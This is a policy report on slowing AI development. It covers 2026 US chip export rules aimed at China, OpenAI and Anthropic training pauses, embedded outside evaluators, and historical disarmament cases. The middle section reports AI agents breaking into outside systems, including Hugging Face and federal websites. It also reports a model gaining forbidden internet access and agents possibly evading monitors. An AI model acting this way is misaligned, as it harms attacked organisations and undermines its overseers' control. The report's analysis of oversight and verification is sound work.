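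The same rule could therefore delay China by most of a year or hardly at all. BIS will judge applications case by case, and the rule lists no factors for it to consider. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

A delay in compute also does not cause an equal delay in ability, because Chinese labs can learn from published methods, train on the outputs of American models, or use stolen models. For these reasons, ChinaTalk expects the gap between Chinese and American models to be smaller than the gap in compute, although companies still need chips to serve a copied model to many users.

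### What enforcement would take

BIS had only eight export-control officers posted abroad in 2025, Mint reports, and the single one in Southeast Asia worked from Singapore. Congress has provided more money, so there should be 20 by the end of 2026, including new posts in Malaysia and Thailand. There could be 65 a year later if Congress approves the president's budget request.

Even 20 officers could cover the biggest sites. If three campuses in Johor hold most of the rented chips, one officer in Malaysia could visit each of them every week. Smaller sites are harder to find. The threshold corresponds to less than 1 MW, but searches with satellite images become unreliable below about 10 MW. BIS therefore has to find these sites through suppliers' records, which will not be accurate if the supplier is part of the scheme.

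Site visits can also fail to detect smuggling. In the case with replica servers, according to the indictment, an officer went to a Southeast Asian warehouse in December 2025 and saw dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines. Prosecutors allege that the company shipped its servers, worth at least $510 million, on to China. Officers often arrange visits with the sites in advance, which makes this deception easier.

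Under the new rule, inspectors also have to find out who rents the chips. They would need contracts, payment records and ownership documents, and, for recommender systems, some evidence of what the chips compute. BIS also expects about 100 more licence applications a year, and its processing times have already grown sharply.

Operators that break the rules risk fines, criminal charges or being put on a trade blacklist that would cut them off from American chips. BIS may also act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Large operators that need NVIDIA's next generation of chips have good reason to comply, but small ones with only Chinese customers have less to lose. Some people in the industry expect these small companies to disappear and smuggle their chips into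 China.

Some companies have already changed their plans. In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle dropped a deal under which Tencent would reportedly have rented 100,000 chips for five years, according to ChinaTalk. On 20 November the Malaysian arm of Damac, a Dubai data-centre company that reportedly serves Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal it had announced four days earlier. Damac has not explained why. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that probably needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. If others follow, the chips in Malaysia will keep running for different users, and the rule would reduce the computing power available to China but not the world's total.

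It is less certain that the government will keep up the pressure. BIS's announcement attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so BIS must enforce a rule it did not take the lead in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump also pressed NVIDIA's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had left in November amid scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang and returned 11 days later.

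BIS has also postponed its 50% Affiliates Rule during the trade truce with China. The rule would extend BIS's blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. BIS suspended it until 9 November 2026 and then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

### The arguments for relaxing the limits

China can retaliate by limiting mineral exports. It dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it has suspended its limits on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing extended this suspension after the November rule and is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. If Washington values the truce, it could reasonably prefer a mild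 version of the chip limits to a new shortage of minerals.

NVIDIA and others who favour sales also argue that a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software. Weak demand for the H20 in late 2025 is evidence against this argument, because permission to sell American chips creates little dependence if Beijing discourages companies from buying them.

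The argument is stronger for renting chips than for selling them. The United States can still put pressure on the owner of a chip in Johor, but it loses that power if the chip is in Shenzhen. Some Southeast Asian operators had written clauses into their contracts with Chinese customers that let them end the service if American rules changed. Allowing supervised rental could preserve that power and give Chinese companies less reason to smuggle chips. But it would also let them train their best models on the rented chips in the meantime, which the limits were meant to prevent.

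Tighter limits harm countries outside the dispute. Companies have spent more than $30 billion on data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, largely for Chinese customers, and may have to cut prices to attract other customers in their place. Holland & Knight warns that the rules on manufacturing will immediately disrupt some chip designers in Israel.

### The argument that they failed

The Institute for Progress estimates that renting and smuggling together supply about 46% of China's AI computing power. Researchers in China and the United States, cited by Mint, say Chinese models are only about six months behind American ones. Several of the leading Chinese models apparently ran on chips that the United States had not licensed for China.

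These facts show that Chinese companies got around the limits on a large scale, but judging the limits' effect requires an estimate of what China would have had without them. The licence applications give some idea. Chinese companies sought 3.4 million chips in six months, more than half of the 6 million H100-equivalents implied by ChinaTalk's estimate of their entire supply. They probably asked for more than they expected to get, and Beijing might have blocked some of the purchases. Even if only a third of that demand was real, it was more than a million chips in half a year, about as much as Chinese companies were renting abroad in total.

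## Companies' pauses in their own AI training

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude, paused some of their own training. Unlike companies held back by export limits, they had the chips they wanted. They paused after AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

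Most of these pauses covered only reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that comes after the developer pretrains a model on huge amounts of text. In RL, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI considered RL on its leading models especially risky because it can combine advanced abilities with access to tools and networks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A company that pauses RL can still pretrain its next model.

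| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Length | Outside check that it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs and tests of new safeguards | Two weeks | None reported |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | That run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Still on hold on 18 August | None reported |
| OpenAI, September | RL, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Tests of the company's defences | 11 days, by its own count | None reported |
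| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Other training | Several weeks, and longer for some environments | None reported |
| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of the next model | Security work and use of existing models | At least six weeks, from November to January | None reported, though an evaluator has staff inside |

In every case the company itself decides when to resume.

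### OpenAI's summer pause

On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research systems, and it shut down a service that its training runs depended on, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. OpenAI soon restored a more limited version and then decided for each workload whether it could restart. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

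OpenAI publicly disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. Outsiders could not have checked the pause while it was happening because they did not know its terms. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

A separate restriction began on 7 August. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy. According to Fortune, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point until it had worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the requirement as slowing development. OpenAI slowed development. It stopped only the Astra work that did not meet stricter security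 rules, and many Astra and cyber workloads were still on hold on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. It required "more evidence of alignment" before proceeding, meaning evidence that the model would behave as intended. The company didn't specify a test or score that would be enough, so if it starts the run, outsiders can't tell whether it has obtained that evidence or has waited as long as it wanted to.

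### Where the computing went

A company can carry out a pause without reducing its total amount of training, because it can reassign the chips to other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the number of chips assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

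OpenAI reports these changes as percentages, which are enough to work out how computing was split before the restrictions. If Astra-class models had 100 units, they lost 59, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. That gain was a 17.2% increase, so the other models must have started with about 290 units.

| RL computing, in units | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59 |
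| Other models | 293 | 343 | +50 |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −9 |

The restriction more than halved the computing for the model it covered and reduced total computing by about 2%. OpenAI says researchers also described finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. The figures cover only one week of RL, and they count assigned chips, some of which may have been idle. OpenAI is the only source for the figures, but it probably wouldn't have published them if it wanted to exaggerate its sacrifice.

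If OpenAI intended the August restriction to keep Astra out of insecure environments, it worked, even though the chips were moved to less capable models. But the restriction is not evidence that OpenAI trained less.

The evidence of a real reduction is better for July. OpenAI reports a "sharp decline" in RL computing after it shut down the service on 20 July, while teams rebuilt their work inside the new restrictions. Most of the computing that Astra-class RL used between then and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. But a complete two-week stop would remove only about 4% of a year's RL computing, and if the company postponed runs rather than cancelling them, it did the same computing later.

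A lasting safeguard can take more computing away from training than a pause does. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools on its more capable models, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored inference. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task. If the monitoring runs on the same chips, they can do about 17% less of the monitored work for as long as the rule lasts. The overhead varies a lot between workloads, so these figures indicate only the rough scale.

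OpenAI is also adding capacity. *Pacing our model development*, the OpenAI newsletter that explained the slowdown, also announced that the company had joined a project of about 8 GW in southern Ohio. At one kilowatt each, that is enough for 8 million H100-equivalents, or 40% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A two-week pause is tiny compared with this expansion, although the site will take years to build and OpenAI may not use all of it.

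### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second pause was wider. In September, one of its research models gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models.

Reports disagree about when the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean a pause of 29 days. But in a statement quoted by the Indian news agency ANI, OpenAI said that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, so NDTV's "2 September" is probably a typo for that date.

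An Associated Press report carried by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, gives a third date for the decision, Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI stopped some work on the 20th and widened or announced the halt on the 25th, in which case the full pause may have lasted only six days.

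OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". As with the August condition, OpenAI itself judged whether the condition was met, but this time it described what it had done to gain that confidence. It used teams of agents to attack its own defences, fixed the weaknesses they found, and barred internet access during the training of its leading models. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

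The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For the previous 22 days, twice the length of the pause, anyone relying on OpenAI's last announcement would have thought training was still halted.

News reports of the resumption also mention a review by METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit organisations that study AI risks. The review was a pilot from earlier in 2026, not an audit of the pause, and METR and Redwood published it on 22 October. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs.

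### Anthropic's summer halt and winter delay

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI described its first pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations since 23 July. It had also paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. According to Nolan's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), the reason was similar to OpenAI's: agents in test environments had taken unauthorised action on the internet.

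If "several weeks" means at least two, some of those environments were already paused when Anthropic said its guardrails made a pause unnecessary. The company may have meant only that it did not need a pause as broad as OpenAI's. Some environments were still paused at the end of August, and it is unclear whether all of them have since resumed.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that no particular danger prompted the delay. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security and to set up computers that better protect its models from theft. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new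 AI model*, the company has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The delay is hard to verify because only Anthropic knows when the training run would otherwise have begun. Runs can start late for many reasons, including late hardware, and outsiders cannot distinguish such delays from a postponement for safety. There is no sign that Anthropic relabelled an ordinary delay, but the public cannot rule it out.

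The effect on total training is also unknown. During the six weeks, chips reserved for pretraining can run experiments, do RL on existing models or serve customers, and judging by OpenAI's figures, researchers would probably find such uses quickly. The postponed run could even be bigger than planned. If Anthropic's computing power grew as fast as the world's, which tripled in 2025, it would increase by about 13% in six weeks.

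Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a release protects the public from a model's faults, but it doesn't limit training. It may free some of the chips that would have served the new model's users.

To slow development, one of Anthropic's new rules requires the company to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the shorter period to pressure from competition and investors. A METR study found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The wait slows Anthropic less than that finding might suggest, because researchers can still use the previous model and lose only the new model's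 improvement over it.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

No rule required Anthropic to delay its run, because nine months earlier the company had given up its main promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under this version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, the company publishes plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models.

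Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its influence over research and regulation. In his November essay, Amodei called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. But he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

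If three developers are about equally advanced, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would let all three continue however dangerous their models became. Under the old pledge, outsiders also knew in advance what should trigger a pause, whereas the new policy leaves more to the company's judgement. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the policy, told Time magazine in February that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. He welcomed the greater openness about risks.

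Later events partly support each side. After dropping its promise, Anthropic still paused some training in the summer and postponed a run in the autumn, without any pledge to do so. But it chose the length and scope of each pause, and none was long enough to test whether it would accept falling behind its competitors. OpenAI's framework still contained a commitment in August, which may have helped bring about the Astra restrictions but did not stop OpenAI from moving most of the chips to other models.

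### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Such evaluators could confirm a pause by looking at the schedule of training jobs.

By early December, Anthropic had largely kept its promise for one evaluator, METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. On 16 November, OpenAI announced four evaluators with narrower tasks.

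| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
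| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Four months, mainly with pre-approved staff |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest RL run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

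METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. Anthropic can't veto its findings and can remove only narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Accenture is a weaker choice because Anthropic pays for its work and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

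At OpenAI, critics say the access is far from what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. The new terms are still better than those in the summer, when the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Those researchers had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly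 worse than a human researcher's.

Apollo Research has also secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Staff may also hesitate to speak. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

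What evaluators study matters more for verifying a pause than how much access they have. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that none of the four projects at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR will see saved copies of the model and other records from OpenAI's largest RL run. These might show when that run was active, but they would not show whether other runs had taken over its chips.

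METR is better placed to check a pause at Anthropic, where its remit includes the company's practices. It could establish whether Anthropic waits until January to start pretraining its next model, and how the company uses the reserved chips in the meantime, without seeing the model architecture, which Anthropic keeps off limits.

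## Earlier withdrawals of weapons, military bases and telecom equipment

It is too early to know whether the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic will have a lasting effect. Some government promises to give up weapons, bases and equipment are decades old, so they can be compared with what happened afterwards.

| Case | Promise | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reactor, North Korea | Shut down in 2007, as a step towards abandoning it | International inspectors until April 2009, then only satellites | Running again since 2013, with breaks |
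| Iran's nuclear programme | Limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium, agreed in 2015 | International inspectors | Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, then openly exceeded them |
| Soviet biological weapons | None at all, under a treaty of 1972 | Nobody | Secret expansion |
| Futenma air base, Japan | Return of the land within five to seven years of 1996 | The two governments | Not returned by 2026, and no date set |
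| Huawei equipment in British networks | Out of network cores by January 2023, later December 2023, and out of 5G by the end of 2027 | The communications regulator | BT missed the extended core deadline, while most other operators seemed on course |

### Yongbyon: a demolished tower and a working reactor

Yongbyon is North Korea's main nuclear complex, and its 5 MW reactor produces plutonium for weapons. In February 2007 North Korea agreed with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea to shut and seal the complex "for the purpose of eventual abandonment", according to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022). In July an IAEA team confirmed that five facilities had shut down, and it put seals on them (IAEA, 2007). Inspectors stayed for 21 months, and the reactor remained off throughout.

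In June 2008 North Korea demolished the reactor's cooling tower. The reactor itself remained, although the demolition looked final. In April 2009 North Korea told the inspectors to remove their seals and cameras and leave. It also announced that it was extracting plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and reported finishing by the end of August.

The reactor could run without its cooling tower. Satellite images from March to June 2013 showed new trenches beside the reactor building, and the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2013) suggested that a rearranged cooling system might let the reactor restart without a new tower. By August there were signs that it was running. The work on the cooling system had taken about five months.

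North Korea reversed another demolition even faster. In May 2018 it blew up the tunnels of its nuclear test site in front of journalists. It began digging to reopen one of them in March 2022, and the IAEA thought the work might have been complete by May.

The 2007 shutdown also did not cover uranium enrichment, a second way of making bomb material. In November 2010 North Korea showed visitors a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use. The hall was inside the fuel factory, one of the five facilities that inspectors had monitored until they left in April 2009. The visitors heard that construction had started that same month.

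North Korea probably did not develop the technology in those 19 months. In 2002 the IAEA had asked it about reports of an enrichment programme and received no answer. The agency has since concluded that a walled complex at Kangson, near the capital, resembles the Yongbyon plant and is older. North Korea could therefore give up its reactor for a few years while it worked on enrichment elsewhere.

Inspectors also lacked a complete baseline for the reactor's fuel. In 2009 they saw too few fuel rods for the three full loads the reactor needed after 2013, and the equipment they saw at the fuel factory could not have made more. The IAEA does not know where the rest of the fuel came from.

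Since 2009 the IAEA has had to rely on satellite images and published material, which can mislead. In August 2021 the enrichment plant's cooling units disappeared, which could have looked like a shutdown, but other signs indicated that the plant was still operating, possibly with a different cooling system. Anyone who uses satellite images to check whether a data centre has closed could be misled in the same way.

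North Korea's nuclear capacity is now much larger than when it demolished the tower. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, compared with six in the hall that visitors saw in 2010. A further extension to that older plant was complete on the outside by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The 5 MW reactor is probably still running, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *МААЕ* (2026).

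An earlier freeze at Yongbyon also collapsed, but it had a more lasting effect than the later demolition of part of a finished facility. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, inspectors monitored the same five facilities until December 2002. North Korea stopped building two much larger reactors, of 50 MW and 200 MW, and never resumed.

### Iran: limits that inspectors could count

Iran's 2015 agreement with six other countries let it keep enriching uranium within limits. It could run up to 5,060 centrifuges for the first ten years. For fifteen years it could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67% or less, while weapons usually need about 90%. In return, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

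Inspectors in Iran monitored uranium mines and mills, centrifuge workshops and stores of surplus centrifuges, as well as the centrifuge halls. They used cameras, counted and numbered equipment, and visited some places daily. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes most of these checks as ordinary nuclear inspection methods that the IAEA applied more often or at more kinds of site. Iran also needed approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports. To build a bomb in secret, it would have had to hide several stages of production at once.

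Iran also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access to undeclared sites. The protocol had no end date, while the other monitoring terms would have expired after 10 to 25 years.

The limits on Iran's nuclear programme took effect in January 2016, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main ones. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg stockpile limit and then the 3.67% enrichment limit. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and by April it was enriching uranium to 60%.

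Iran announced these breaches, and inspectors could confirm them quickly because they already knew how much uranium it had. They also took samples at three undeclared sites and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Baker counts this as a success for the Additional Protocol, although Iran's limited cooperation meant that inspectors never learned the details.

The nuclear agreement with Iran restricted its programme for about three and a half years, and ended for political reasons rather than because the inspections failed. Iran had little reason to accept the limits once it had lost the benefits. It could also expand again quickly, because it had put most of its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness, because it would switch chips off without destroying them. Baker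 still thinks the agreement with Iran and the 1994 agreement with North Korea probably slowed both programmes, because each country complied for years.

### The Soviet Union: a complete ban without inspections

On paper, the treaty on biological weapons was much stricter than Iran's agreement, because it banned their development, production and possession altogether. Countries signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. The original British draft included on-site checks and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014).

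Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Many of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that the programme used genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons.

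A count of finished weapons would have missed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme, because at least seven or eight factories were on standby to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Soviet membership of the Biological Weapons Convention was therefore what this report calls a nominal withdrawal. The treaty had been in force for more than 14 years when the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989 and told British and American officials what he knew.

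The United States wasn't inspected either, but it did give up its biological weapons. President Nixon ended the programme in November 1969, and the country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. The lack of inspections therefore doesn't explain why the Soviet Union cheated, though it does explain why Soviet leaders could deny the cheating for so long.

It also left the United States unable to prove that it had complied. The FBI and the US Army were already running a disinformation campaign, and after 1969 they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued. They stopped in 1971. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the false messages did not affect the Soviet decision. But inspections would have given Moscow a better way than spying to check whether the American programme had ended.

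Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. That September it agreed to give Britain and the United States access to its military laboratories, but negotiations over the visits failed and ended in 1996. Foreigners did gain access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, because American and European programmes were paying to convert them to civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so they could confirm the change in only part of the old programme.

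### Futenma: a return that depends on a replacement

Easy verification has not led to the return of the Futenma air base. The base is in the middle of Ginowan, a city on the Japanese island of Okinawa, where anyone can see whether the US Marine Corps has left. In April 1996 Japan and the United States announced that the land would return to Japan within five to seven years, by 2003 at the latest. Jiji Press' *Futenma Base Site Not Yet Returned to Japan, 30 Yrs On* (2026) reports that the two governments still have no firm date.

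The promise to return Futenma's land to Japan always depended on the Marines first getting a substitute airfield elsewhere on Okinawa. The governments chose Henoko, a coastal area in the city of Nago, where Japan is filling in the sea for runways. Okinawa's prefectural government and many voters oppose the project. By 2019 the expected construction time had nearly doubled and the cost had tripled. The Japan Times (2019) concluded that Futenma could not close before the 2030s.

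The commitments in official documents have been more cautious than the original promise. Japan's Ministry of Defense (2013) called the dates in its plan for returning bases on Okinawa "best-case estimates", which could be pushed back if work on the replacement sites was delayed.

The condition may also be harder to meet than it first appeared. In 2017 the US Congress's Government Accountability Office noted that Henoko's two runways would be shorter than Futenma's. Jiji Press' *Long Runway Sought for Futenma Base Site Return to Japan* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the US Defense Department held that it would not return Futenma unless a replacement facility had a long runway. Jiji Press' *Koizumi Denies Japan-U.S. Discrepancy over Return of Futenma Site* (2026) reports that Japan's defence minister denied any disagreement and said the land would be returned if the move to Henoko went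 ahead as agreed. Both statements can be true only if the agreed plan provides a long runway.

Work at Henoko continues. In June 2026 Japan started filling a new section on the eastern side, next to one it had begun in November 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Fresh Landfill Work Begins in Henoko for U.S. Base Transfer* (2026).

A government that insists on keeping a military capability can't reasonably close a base before its replacement is ready. But under this condition the Marines lose nothing while they wait, and local opposition to the new base keeps the old one open. If the plan succeeds, the people of Ginowan will get their land back and Okinawa will have an air base in Nago instead. That would be displacement as this report defines it, and both governments intended it from the start.

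xAI's plan for its turbines in Southaven is similar, because the temporary ones go as permanent power arrives. There, however, the state's order gives each turbine its own retirement date.

### Huawei in Britain: firm deadlines and an available substitute

Britain's removal of Huawei equipment also depended on replacements, but operators could buy them from other suppliers. In 2020 the government announced that it would ban the Chinese company's equipment from 5G mobile networks on security grounds. American sanctions had added to its concerns by cutting Huawei off from the chip technology it relied on. The ban became legally binding in October 2022, when the government sent directions to 35 operators. Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* describes 12 requirements.

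The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* lists the main deadlines for telecom operators. They had to stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks immediately. They had to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, the central systems that direct calls and data, by 31 December 2023, and from 5G networks entirely by the end of 2027.

The government had already moved the core deadline. It was 28 January 2023 during the consultation, according to SCL's *UK government consults on legal direction to restrict Huawei in UK telecoms*. Silicon UK's *BT Risks Fine As Huawei Removal Deadline Nears* reports that operators had blamed Covid lockdowns for delays. Comms Business' *BT misses deadline for Huawei removal* says the government extended the deadline twice, but the consultation and the final direction show only one change, of 11 months.

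BT, one of Britain's largest operators, missed even the later deadline. It had moved its 4G and 5G services off Huawei's core equipment but had not finished moving 2G and 3G. BT said more than 99% of its core traffic no longer used Huawei equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *BT misses Huawei equipment decommission deadline*.

The 99% figure measures traffic, while the rule was about equipment. Old equipment that carries few calls could still be a security risk if it gives an attacker a way into the core network. But the missed deadline didn't mean the policy had failed, since BT had replaced the systems that nearly all its customers used.

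BT did meet an earlier deadline for reducing Huawei's share of its radio network, the masts and antennas that connect to phones. ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024) reports that EE, BT's mobile brand, got below the 35% limit, and that most other operators seemed to be making enough progress.

The public has had less information than the regulator. Ofcom had to report on the core removal by 31 March 2024, and its *Freedom of Information request* (2024) shows that someone was still asking to see that report in June.

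British operators that miss a deadline risk fines of up to 10% of their revenue or £100,000 a day. They could also comply without cutting service or capacity. BT, for example, could replace Huawei's equipment with Ericsson's. The case therefore shows that companies will replace a supplier under legal pressure, but it provides little evidence about whether they would give up capacity.

### How far the nuclear comparison fits AI chips

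Baker wrote the 2023 paper mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, two years before leading the study of six layers of checks. The paper looks at three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring weapons, limits on American and Russian missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. In each, the strongest widely used inspection system has had no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems failed. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while inspectors checked only the declared ones. Iraq's programme used buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

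That record is encouraging but short. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while an Additional Protocol was in force, and it denies seeking a weapon. An inspection system that missed half of all attempts would still have had an even chance of catching that one case. The public record also leaves out any undiscovered cheating, as Baker acknowledges. Inspectors rarely found secret sites unaided. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, they began investigating mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies.

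AI chips are more like centrifuges than like a reactor, which stays in place and needs a lot of cooling water. Chips and centrifuges both fit into an ordinary building. But enrichment scatters uranium particles, which inspectors can find long after the work has stopped. Chips leave no comparable trace, so an inspector who reaches an empty hall can't tell what the missing chips computed.

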